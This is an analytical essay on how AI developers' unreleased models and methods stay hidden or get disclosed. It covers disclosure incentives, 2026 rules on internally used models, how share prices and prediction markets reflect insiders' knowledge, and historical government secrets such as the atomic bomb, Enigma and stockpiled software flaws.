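Suppose five companies have internal models that are 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 months ahead of anything on sale. Outsiders know this spread, but not which company has which lead. Each company wants to look as far ahead as possible, perhaps to attract investors, and can prove its lead without any drawback.

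1. If all five stay silent, outsiders credit each with the average, 6 months. The companies with 9 and 12 months do better by speaking.
2. Outsiders now know that a silent company has 0, 3 or 6 months, which averages 3. The company with 6 months speaks.
3. The average of the remaining two is 1.5 months, so the company with 3 months speaks as well.

Only the company with no lead stays silent, and everyone knows why.

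In 1983, Robert Verrecchia considered what happens when disclosure harms the company. Suppose that proving a lead helps rivals, and that this harms the company as much as losing 2 months of apparent lead would. The companies with leads of 6, 9 and 12 months still disclose them. The company with a 3-month lead stays silent, because disclosing would leave it with the equivalent of 1 month, while silence gets it credit for 1.5, the average of 0 and 3. Outsiders can then infer only that a silent company has either no lead or a small one.

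In that example, every company loses the same amount by announcing its lead. In AI, the company with the most to reveal may lose the most, because its announcement could point rivals to a method they had not considered. Suppose the company with a 12-month lead would lose 10 months by announcing it, while the others would still lose 2. The leader stays silent, because announcing would leave it with only 2 months. Outsiders then estimate a silent company's lead at 5.25 months, the average of 0, 3, 6 and 12. The company with a 6-month lead also stays silent, because announcing would leave it with 4. Only the company with a 9-month lead announces, and outsiders cannot tell the strongest company from the three weakest.

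The Riemann proof suggests that disclosure has real drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues list others. A company that discloses how it divides its computing power may reveal a new training run well before release, and news that it is using more of that power internally may push competitors to do the same.

People may also stay silent for ordinary reasons. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a computer-checked proof of their Euler result by 22 August but said nothing publicly for two weeks because they wanted to publish something people could read. In August, US congressman Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at the testing firm Irregular had noticed unusual activity in certain test environments before 23 July. Anthropic's reply did not address the question, so Casar asked again. The company may have had something to hide, or it may not have known the answer.

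### What the law requires

A duty to report would make a company's silence less ambiguous, since the company could no longer stay quiet just to avoid the drawbacks of disclosure. Several laws now impose such duties, and some extend to models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares three laws and one bill as they stood in January 2026.

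| Law | Does it cover models used only internally? | What regulators receive | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if the company uses them "extensively" | Confidential risk summaries every quarter, and reports of serious incidents within 15 days | No register of the developers it covers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same wording, but only in New York | Similar summaries, and incident reports within 72 hours | No protection for whistleblowers |
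| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Apparently, if the company puts them into service for its own use | A detailed report once a model is on the market, and mainly a general safety framework before that | The developer decides which changes are big enough to require a new assessment |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US federal bill) | Not for enforcement, which starts only with external release | Code, data and model weights on request | Regulators must already know which company to ask |

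New York's law takes effect at the start of 2027, so the relevant rules in December 2026 are California's and the EU's.

Kwon and Casper find three gaps, the first of which is scope. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "extensively". Anthropic's heavy use of Model 2 would presumably count as extensive, but its use of Model 1, which hardly anyone there will use, might not. In the EU, the exemption for systems built purely for scientific research is narrow, but a company still has to decide where research ends and ordinary use begins.

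The second gap is that the rules assume a finished product, while an internal model may change from week to week. The Navier–Stokes agents switched to a newer version of their model during a four-day effort. It would be hard to specify which model a quarterly summary covered. The summary could also arrive late. Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview in February and the company announced it in early April, so a first-quarter summary might have reached the state at about the same time as the announcement.

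The third gap is that regulators depend on what companies tell them. Neither state law provides for independent checks, and regulators see summaries rather than the underlying test data. They could demand more if they knew what to look for, but they would need the missing information to know that. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site with access to live monitoring data.

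A regulator with older, more general powers can sometimes learn much more than a quarterly summary reveals. In the autumn of 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. But such demands are part of an investigation into particular companies and don't provide a regular account of what models exist, and the public may never see the answers.

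Charnock and colleagues propose to fill in what the laws leave vague by having developers report on their internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Among other things, a developer would disclose how its internal models relate to its public ones, how the internal models score on a few benchmarks relevant to AI research, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. New scores would be due at every major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. The proposal also covers models the developer sells, if it uses them for sensitive work such as AI research.

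The public would get summaries, sometimes after a delay, to protect trade secrets, while regulators and trusted reviewers would get the details. This would help governments more than it would help rivals or investors, who would still have to guess the size of a company's lead.

Charnock and colleagues suggest two benchmarks, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but concede that the most capable models may be close to saturating them. They also suggest measuring the share of a company's internal computing use that goes to its internal models rather than its public ones. This measure should stay useful for longer because it records what the company does with its models instead of how they score. If staff moved most of their work to a model that nobody could buy, that would be a strong sign that the model was much better than the public ones, whatever its test results.

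## Can markets price what only insiders know?

Investors in AI companies want to know how good the unreleased models are, and when they trade on what they learn, they move a price that everybody can see. In 1970 the economist Eugene Fama distinguished three forms of market efficiency by how much information share prices reflect. In the weak form, prices reflect all the information in past prices, so nobody gains by studying charts. In the semi-strong form, they reflect all public information, such as accounts, news and published test scores. In the strong form, they reflect all information, including what only insiders know.

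Suppose a company's shares are worth 150 each if it has a certain secret training method and 100 if it doesn't. Outsiders think there is a 10 percent chance that it has the method. In the semi-strong form, the price is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 150 = 105, whether or not the company has the method. If the company has it and announces it, the price rises 43 percent, to 150. In the strong form, the price reaches 150 as soon as the company finds the method, so the announcement doesn't move it.

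Only a market that was efficient in the strong form would price a secret correctly, and Fama regarded that form as a benchmark rather than a description of real markets. Evidence already showed that company insiders and the specialists who ran trading on the New York Stock Exchange profited from information that others lacked.

### How a secret gets into a price

A price can reflect a secret only after some trader finds it out, which usually costs money. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices therefore cannot reveal everything. If they did, nobody would pay to investigate. But then prices would contain none of the information an investigation would find, and investigating would pay well.

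In the example, a fund that learns the truth while the price is 105 expects to gain 9 on each share it trades. One time in ten it buys and gains 45, and nine times in ten it sells short, betting on a fall, and gains 5. If the investigation costs 5 million and the fund can trade a million shares, it should investigate. As more funds do the same, their trades push the price towards the truth and the expected gain shrinks until it equals the cost of 5 a share. The price therefore has to stay far enough from the truth to cover the cost of investigating. Other people can't reliably infer the findings from the price, because it also moves for unrelated reasons, such as a pension fund selling shares to raise cash.

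Prices should therefore reflect more of the information that costs little to collect. Investors can estimate an AI company's computing power from outside, but they may have no lawful way to discover its secret training methods, however much they spend. Its share price probably reflects its computing power much better than those methods.

Albert Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) describes what happens when one trader does know the truth. Other people buy and sell at random, and dealers set the price after seeing only the total of all orders. A large purchase would give the insider away, so the insider buys a moderate amount, and the dealers raise the price somewhat in case the orders come from someone who knows something. If there is a single round of trading, the price moves on average exactly half of the way to the true value. By that rule, the shares in the example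 would rise from 105 to 127.50. (Kyle assumed a bell curve of possible values rather than two, so the half is only approximate here.)

With many rounds of trading, the insider spreads the purchases over the whole period before the truth comes out, so the price rises steadily on average and reaches the true value just before the announcement. If the company plans to reveal its method in six months, the price will have closed about half of the gap to the true value after three. A secret that is far from disclosure has hardly affected the price. Kyle's insider can also trade freely, but the law, a shortage of money or the risk of betting too early stops many real insiders.

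### Pricing the average secret

The price of 105 can be right on average even though it is wrong for every single company. Suppose there are ten such companies and one of them has the method. Nine of the shares are worth 100 each and the tenth is worth 150, so an investor who buys one share in each company pays 1,050 for shares worth 1,050. The investor overpays by 5 for each of the nine and underpays by 45 for the tenth.

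How much a disclosure moves the price depends on what outsiders already suspected:

| Outsiders' probability of a secret | Price before disclosure | Change if the company has it | Change if outsiders learn it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 100.50 | +49 percent | −0.5 percent |
| 10 percent | 105 | +43 percent | −5 percent |
| 50 percent | 125 | +20 percent | −20 percent |
| 90 percent | 145 | +3 percent | −31 percent |

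The same reasoning applies to hidden models. If investors assume that every developer is about four months ahead of its public models, a company with a four-month lead is priced correctly without disclosing anything, and releasing that progress should not move its shares. Markets can price the average amount of hidden progress, so only a departure from that average, such as a lead of twelve months or no lead at all, would surprise investors.

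Investors may also misjudge the average company. Owning all ten companies protects an investor who does not know which one has the secret, but not one who underestimates the whole industry. The forecasters who gave a 10 percent chance of another Millennium Prize solution by the end of 2026 were in a similar position to the outsiders in the example. The Riemann proof may mean they underestimated the unreleased models, or only that a one-in-ten event happened.

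A jump in the price is also no evidence of a jump in capability. Even if the company in the example had developed its method in small steps over two years, the price would still rise by 43 percent in one day.

### Why a secret is hard to sell

The owner of a secret could make money by selling it to other companies, which would also bring it into wider use. But as Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962, a buyer cannot judge what information is worth before having it, and no longer needs to pay for it afterward. If a researcher offers a rival developer a method that halves the cost of training, the developer will want to hear how it works before agreeing to a price, and the explanation gives the method away.

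Inventors can partly protect an idea while they try to sell it. A patent lets them explain an invention without losing it, but it publishes the method, and the owner would struggle to prove that a rival was using the method in the rival's data centre. Investors can sign a nondisclosure agreement, although venture capital firms usually refuse because they hear many similar proposals. A company can instead hire the inventors. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license technology from Character.AI, a chatbot company founded by Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and both returned to Google.

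AI developers also have an unusually good solution, because they can demonstrate a model, for example with a proof that buyers can check, without revealing how they trained it. The demonstration shows that the method works, but not whether it will keep working at a larger scale or whether rivals already have it.

Investors have an easier task than rivals because they need a share of the profits, not the method itself. But they still have to value something they cannot examine. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised money in April 2025 at a $32 billion valuation without a product. A few months later, Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, also before releasing anything.

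These prices seem to reflect what a secret method is worth on average, across companies that may or may not have one. If Safe Superintelligence would be worth $1 trillion after a success and nothing after a failure, its $32 billion valuation implies a 3.2 percent chance of success, ignoring the return investors want for waiting and taking the risk. The founders' records and what another company would pay to hire their staff could justify such a price even if the company had no secret method. The valuations show that investors will pay for the chance of a secret method, but not that they can tell which companies have one.

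### Anthropic's shares

Most listed companies that build leading AI models earn their money from other businesses, so their share prices reveal little about unreleased models. Anthropic's share price is a more direct test, but it can't be used to study the company's August disclosure of Model 2, which came three months before public trading began. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) notes that the shares had no public market before the offering.

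Until then, the best price came from occasional private deals. In April, days after Anthropic decided not to put Mythos Preview on general sale, *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) gave the company's valuation as about $380 billion. By August the latest figure was about $965 billion, according to *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026). The valuation grew about 2.5-fold, but quarterly revenue grew 2.4-fold, from $4.73 billion in the first quarter to more than $11.5 billion in the second, so sales alone could explain the increase.

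吕 reads the August risk report as a message to investors before the listing, since a stronger unreleased model suggests that a company is still at the frontier. Investors at the meetings before the listing were instead asking about Chinese open models, Anthropic's disputes with the US government, and the fall in SpaceX's shares after its own listing.

A better hidden model may add less to a company's value than one might expect. American businesses were spending only 11.4 percent of their Anthropic model budgets on Fable 5, the best model they could buy, because many tasks did not need it. *Anthropic* (2026), by analysts at the financial data company PitchBook, estimates that a lead on benchmarks halves every six to twelve months, while the cost to customers of switching suppliers lasts much longer. A share is a claim on many years of profits, and such a lead affects only the first few of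 those years unless the company uses it to build the next one.

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October. American law requires a prospectus to tell buyers the important facts about a business, and buyers can sue over serious omissions, but a company need not explain how it trains its models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the listed risks included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", the Pentagon and Dario Amodei's reputation. The filing mostly disclosed the company's finances and governance, which helps a semi-strong market price the company from public information but does not reveal its technical secrets.

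News about revenue did move expectations. When Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came out, before its shares began trading, the company's value implied by prediction markets fell by about 4 percent, according to Mowshowitz. He thinks the fall was small because traders already knew about customers' complaints and had priced in a bad quarter.

Anthropic set the price of its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the planned range of $70 to $78. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) cites a press calculation that this valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). The first trade the next day was at $111.50 (*Anthropic-Aktie mit 56 % Rally in 6 Tagen*, 2026). Investors on the exchange paid 34 percent more than Anthropic and its banks had asked, though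 little about its models can have changed overnight.

Two pieces of news about unreleased models followed within days. One was the Riemann proof, which Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November, the second day of trading. Anthropic's shares were already falling that morning, and the announcement did not reverse the fall. Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reported a 6 percent drop before the market opened. Dina's *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (2026) reported a drop of more than 10 percent amid a wider sell-off in AI shares.

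Mills (2026) published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* nearly four hours before the market opened on 24 November. Anthropic's shares fell 9 percent in early trading and dropped below $83. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*, suggested two other causes, a rival backed by Nvidia and a warning from a well-known analyst. Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*, blamed the company's share classes, rising government bond yields and a gap in profits. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, fell about 8 percent that day, so much of the cause probably lay outside Anthropic.

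Even without this confusion, the direction of the price would be hard to interpret. A report that a company has models too dangerous to sell is good news for shareholders because the models are strong, and bad news because the company may never sell them. The two could cancel out, leaving the price unchanged even though investors had learned a great deal. News about a competitor's hidden model makes the price even harder to interpret. On Sunday 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published data that included an unreleased OpenAI model, which might also have made Anthropic's shares less attractive.

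The shares then recovered by 56 percent in six days. They reached a record of $123.18 on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026), while investors were considering whether AI threatened existing cryptography. American agencies said that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, had fallen 13.65 percent in 24 hours to less than $52,000, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026). Traders had to guess whether anybody could already steal the coins or would soon be able to, because anyone who could would have no reason to tell them.

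Anthropic answered Pachocki a day later. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, published scores for three unreleased models, the latest of which scored well above Fable 5.2. It was early Saturday in Beijing and still Friday in New York, so traders had at most a few hours to react before the weekend.

At almost the same time, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that people often overestimate the computing power behind Claude. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and many took far fewer. Investors could not have learned this by counting chips. Anyone who had overestimated the computing power had probably underestimated the methods, because the same models came out of less computing.

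A proper test would need many more disclosures, made at times without other news, and an estimate of how the shares would have moved otherwise. Two weeks of trading are too short to provide that estimate. The shares moved so much in those weeks that an effect of 5 or 10 percent from news about hidden models would have been undetectable. Many of the best-informed people have also hardly begun to trade. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, points out that insider sales and the end of lock-up periods, during which early holders may not sell, are still to come. Even those sales will be hard to interpret, since an employee may sell shares to buy a house.

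### Bets on release dates

Prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, give clearer evidence of insiders trading on AI secrets. A price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30 percent. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on Polymarket and similar sites, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which relays a February 2026 Wired report. The company did not name the employee or describe the trades.

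The data company Unusual Whales has flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts around OpenAI events since March 2023, based on each account's age and trading history and the size of the bet, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*. In one case, 13 new accounts bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, Ground News reports in *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets*. In another, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. It released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*.

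The owners of these accounts are unknown, and a few people will always guess a date correctly by luck. If most of the accounts belonged to insiders, they behaved roughly as Kyle's model predicts, trading shortly before the truth came out and leaving traces that others could notice. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes how the operators of these markets have welcomed insiders, on the theory that their bets provide a "signal".

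The signal covers very little, though. The bets were on when OpenAI would release something, not how good it would be, and they came hours or days before the release, while the release lags lasted months. A prediction market also needs someone to write the question first, which is possible for the date of the next GPT model because everyone knows there will be one, but not for a secret method that outsiders have never imagined.

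### The interest-rate argument

Share prices depend on the fortunes of particular companies, but interest rates depend on the whole economy. In January 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* that markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years. They reasoned from the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. A standard formula in economics is roughly:

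real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth of consumption + yearly risk of extinction

Here γ measures how much less people value extra money as they get richer. With impatience of 1 percent a year, growth of 2 percent, γ equal to 1 and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3 percent. If AI raised growth to 30 percent, the rate would be 31 percent, because people who expect to be rich soon would save less and borrow more. A 10 percent yearly risk that AI kills everyone would add 10 percentage points, because people save less for a future they may not live to see. Expecting either rapid growth or extinction from AI therefore implies high rates. In early 2023 the real yield on 30-year American government bonds was only about 1.5 percent.

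The three turned this into a working paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, with evidence from many countries that real rates are higher where people expect faster growth. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) extended this reasoning to asset prices. Investors who expected transformative AI would pay more for inputs such as chips and electricity, and less for companies that AI could replace. They would also borrow to build the infrastructure AI needs, which would raise interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) adds another reason for high rates. If people's wealth when AI arrives determines how much AI labour they control, they will compete to own capital beforehand. Its main scenarios give one-year rates of 10 to 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition.

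Critics replied that few people at trading firms were thinking about how AI might affect interest rates, so the rates could not reflect a considered forecast. Defenders answered that a trader who expected transformative AI could have profited by borrowing at low rates, and that it would be strange for such a large opportunity to go unused.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields usually fell and stayed lower for weeks. Under the interest-rate argument, they should have risen if each release made transformative AI seem closer. Investors may have priced in better models than the ones they got, so releases are a poor test of hidden progress.

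Long-term yields also respond little to modest probabilities of transformative AI. Suppose a bond makes a single payment in 30 years, and that payment will be worth nearly nothing to its owner if transformative AI arrives first, because the owner will be either very rich or dead. If the probability of this is p, the bond loses a fraction p of its price and its yield rises by −ln(1 − p)/30. A 10 percent chance adds only 0.35 percentage points to the yield, a 25 percent chance about 1 point, and a 50 percent chance 2.3 points. Low yields are therefore strong evidence that investors do not think transformative AI is nearly certain, but weak evidence that they think it is impossible. The real 30-year yield had risen by about 1 point by 2025, though government borrowing and many other things could explain that.

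The argument needs only semi-strong efficiency as long as the important facts are public. Much of the evidence is public, including the trend in test scores, spending on data centres and researchers' published opinions. A private lead of several months also weakens the argument only slightly, because reaching each capability that much earlier hardly changes the chance that transformative AI arrives within 30 years.

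Long-term yields would be more misleading if insiders knew that their current methods would lead to transformative AI within a few years while outsiders thought this unlikely, because yields would reflect the outsiders' view. Insiders could say what they know, and several company leaders have said that transformative AI is near, but a company raising money has an interest in saying this whether or not it is true. Insiders could also borrow and spend, but a few thousand researchers cannot noticeably move the market for government bonds. We can therefore learn something from low interest rates about how investors interpret public evidence, but almost nothing about what the leading developers know, and rates would give little warning of a breakthrough that nobody outside had seen.

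### Why an accurate price does not spread the method

Suppose Kyle's insiders have bought shares in the first example until they cost 150, while the method is still secret. Their trading has corrected the price, but it hasn't given rivals the method, so rivals can't train better models than before. The efficient-market argument about AI depends on competitors using an improvement, and traders can price one correctly without anyone else using it.

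An accurate share price may still help rivals a little. An unexplained rise suggests that there is something to find, and such hints have been valuable in AI. But a share price reflects sales, costs, lawsuits and technology together, so a rival could not tell from it which idea to try, or whether an idea caused the rise at all. The price of OpenAI's or Anthropic's shares would have been much less useful to a competitor than the rumour about the Navier–Stokes problem.

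An accurate price may help the owner of the secret much more. To raise 1 billion, the company in the example would have to sell 9.5 million shares at 105 each, but only 6.7 million at 150. It could spend the money on chips to extend its lead. Its rivals' shares may fall on the same news, and they would then have to sell larger stakes to buy the same chips. Anthropic's listing raised $119.5 billion, counting a private sale alongside it and the extra shares that the banks took up. If investors learned to price hidden progress correctly, the company with the largest hidden lead could finance it most cheaply.

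## What do governments and others who do not seek profit do with a capability nobody else has?

A government can pay for a hidden lead out of taxes without telling taxpayers what they bought, while a company has to persuade investors to pay for one. A government also lacks the profit motive that the efficient-market argument relies on, so it has little reason to sell the result, and a sale would often destroy what it wants. An army, for example, gains more from a new weapon if its enemy has had no time to prepare. An intelligence agency that can read foreign messages loses that ability once its targets find out and change their ciphers.

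Rivalry between states only partly replaces the profit motive. Two governments racing towards the same weapon both have a reason to build the weaker version first, as in Christiano's argument. But each has a reason to hide that version, so it gives nobody else a warning. In the 2021 debate, Christiano treated the atomic bomb as the outer limit of what he found plausible, a case in which somebody could spend $100 billion for a chance at a decisive strategic advantage. He thought it was no coincidence that the bomb came from a country with about 35 percent of the world's munitions spending.

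### Holding a capability and using it in secret

Governments can "sit on" secret technology in two ways, which have different effects. Suppose an agency's system for breaking into computers becomes twice as effective every year. If the agency uses none of the new versions for four years and then uses the latest one, its targets face a 16-fold improvement in a day.

If the agency instead uses every version as soon as it is ready, its targets lose about twice as many secrets each year. The targets can't see the cause of this gradual change and may not notice the losses. If a newspaper exposes the system after four years, people's beliefs change suddenly, although the system did not change that day.

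Many states do some of both, because each use of a secret capability risks revealing it.

### Four secrets and how they ended

| Secret | Holder had it by | Outsiders matched it | Gap | Holder's side disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb (United States) | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years | August 1945 |
| Colossus, an electronic computer (Britain) | Early 1944 | February 1946 | 2 years | 1975 |
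| Public-key cryptography (Britain) | 1973–74 | 1976–77 | About 3 years | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis (United States) | 1974 at the latest | 1990 | At least 16 years | 1994 |

The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, is the usual example of secret progress by a government, but the United States used the bomb soon after building it. The army took over the work in 1942, tested a bomb on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later.

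The project failed to keep its work secret from the Soviet Union, its most important rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in Western journals, and warned Stalin that the Allies were probably working on a bomb. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the design. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, about four years earlier than the CIA had thought most likely.

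British codebreaking in the Second World War is a clearer case of secret use. Polish mathematicians had been reading messages encrypted with the German Enigma machine since the early 1930s, and in July 1939 they shared their methods with Britain and France. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park read their first wartime Enigma messages in January 1940. Commanders used the results throughout the war but hid the source. For example, before attacking a supply convoy in the Mediterranean, they would send a plane over it so that the enemy would think the plane had found it.

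Britain's codebreaking ability grew gradually. Bletchley had one of its main machines in March 1940 and about 200 by 1945. But in 1942 the German navy changed its machine, and Bletchley could not read U-boat messages for about ten months. German commanders felt the effects of the codebreaking for years without working out the cause. The public learned of the codebreaking in 1974, when the former intelligence officer F. W. Winterbotham published *The Ultra Secret*.

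Britain left some of the potential of its Colossus computer unused. Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, designed the machine to help break a German cipher, and ten were running by the end of the war. Britain then dismantled most of them and held the staff to their oath of secrecy. The Bank of England reportedly refused Flowers a loan to build a similar machine because it doubted that one could work, and he could not legally say that he had already built several. The secrecy probably did not delay computing in other countries by much, since the United States unveiled its own electronic computer, ENIAC, in February 1946.

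Public-key cryptography lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that it was possible. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. GCHQ considered these too demanding for the computers of the time and made little use of them. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea independently in 1976, and three researchers at MIT found a method much like Cocks's in 1977. Companies then turned it into products, and it now protects most online shopping. GCHQ did not confirm that it had the idea first until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. The technology's adoption was delayed because GCHQ saw no use for it and had no customers who might have suggested one.

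Differential cryptanalysis is a way of attacking a cipher by encrypting many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and using the differences between the results to work out the key. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method in 1990. They found that it worked well against several ciphers but barely at all against the American government's Data Encryption Standard, which IBM had designed in the 1970s with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA). In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained that IBM had known of the attack by 1974 and had strengthened the cipher against it. IBM kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, which feared that the United States would lose its advantage over other countries if the method were published.

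Outsiders had meanwhile noticed unexplained features in the cipher, and some suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness. The agency was hiding something, but it had helped to make the cipher stronger in this respect.

Both cryptographic secrets date from the early 1970s, but one lasted about three years and the other at least 16. The field and date therefore do little to predict how long a secret will last. Four famous cases also can't show how long secrets typically last, especially since the list excludes any that are still intact.

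### Undisclosed software flaws

Governments' stocks of software flaws are a better source of numbers. An agency that finds a flaw in a popular program can tell the maker, which makes everyone safer, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into its targets' computers. Security researchers call a flaw with no public fix a zero-day, and code that takes advantage of a flaw an exploit.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the research organisation RAND, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. More than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public at the end of the study. An exploit and its flaw lasted 6.9 years on average after discovery. A quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years, and another quarter more than 9.5 years. Exploits the group bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average.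 No feature of a flaw clearly predicted a long life, although the sample may have been too small to show one.

Ablon and Bogart also estimated that other people found less than 1 percent of the flaws within 90 days, about 5.7 percent within a year and 40 percent over the full 14 years. The first two figures are medians across many periods, so an occasional bad year has little effect on them. If the flaws had an average life of 6.9 years and were lost at a constant rate, about 14 percent would become public each year.

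Other estimates suggest that flaws are harder to keep secret. In 2017, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined over 4,300 flaws, mostly in web browsers and Android phones, and found that someone else rediscovered 15 to 20 percent of them within a year. Logan Brown of Exodus Intelligence, which sells exploits, estimated in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that exploits last closer to one year on average, and three at most. His estimate agrees with the RAND figure for bought exploits, so the 6.9-year average may partly reflect the skill of the group that collected the data.

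The RAND data also count only flaws that became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of stockpiling worry more about foreign agencies that find the same flaw and also keep it secret. The data would still make such a flaw look safe to stockpile.

In November 2017 the US government published its rules for deciding whether to disclose security flaws, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. Under these rules, it should disclose a flaw unless it has "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it. Representatives of ten agencies meet monthly to decide, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*. If they vote to disclose, the government tells the product's maker within seven business days when possible, and the NSA, which runs the process, must publish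 an annual report, according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017). In FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), a policy analyst named Wilson objected that "this is policy not law" and that any administration could easily change it.

The government has published few results. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but not how long it had used them before disclosing them. A short report that became public in early 2025 reported 39 disclosures for the 2023 fiscal year, including ten of flaws that the agencies had kept secret after an earlier review. It did not include the number of flaws they were still keeping secret.

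Theft can also end these secrets. The NSA had reportedly used one exploit, EternalBlue, for more than five years before losing control of it. The agency warned Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including some in British hospitals. According to The Washington Times (2017), the White House published its rules amid growing concern over such losses.

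If an agency holds 100 flaws, each with an independent 5.7 percent chance of being rediscovered in a year, it will lose about six in a year and has only a 0.3 percent chance of losing none. At 14 percent a year, it will lose about 14. Its stock shrinks steadily unless it finds replacements, although most of the flaws stay secret for years. A particular flaw might last a month or a decade, so Ablon and Bogart advise attackers who depend on a specific one to plan mostly for the short term.

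### Where the analogy with AI fails

AI methods seem to leak in much less than seven years. The evidence on how quickly rivals catch up suggested that they typically leak within months, or perhaps a year.

One reason is that the leading AI developers are all trying to solve the same few well-known problems, such as how to train a model with less computing power. Once one of them finds a good answer, the others are likely to find it too. Ablon and Bogart suggest that software flaws, by contrast, may rarely be rediscovered because there are so many of them that two searchers seldom find the same one.

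A frontier model is also harder to keep secret than an exploit. A few people can develop an exploit, and those in the RAND data took a median of 22 days to develop after someone had found the flaw. Training a frontier model takes a large staff and a very large data centre, so more people know about it and could take that knowledge to another job.

Secret AI methods and models have some advantages over secret software flaws. A software maker can make a flaw useless by fixing it, but nobody can disable a training method that way, and its original holder can still use it after a rival learns it. Breaking into a computer can also leave traces, whereas an agency could use a secret model to analyse its own files for years without leaving any evidence outside the agency.

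The 2017 figures for how long zero-days last may no longer hold even for software, because AI now does much of the searching for them. Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days by the spring of 2026, and more than 99 percent were still unfixed when Anthropic announced the results, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Governments probably already held some of them, though no outsider can say how many. A commercial model might therefore expose the zero-days an agency is keeping secret faster than rival spies would.

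### How governments controlled AI in 2026

A government can take a capability off the market after companies start selling it, though it can no longer keep it secret. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

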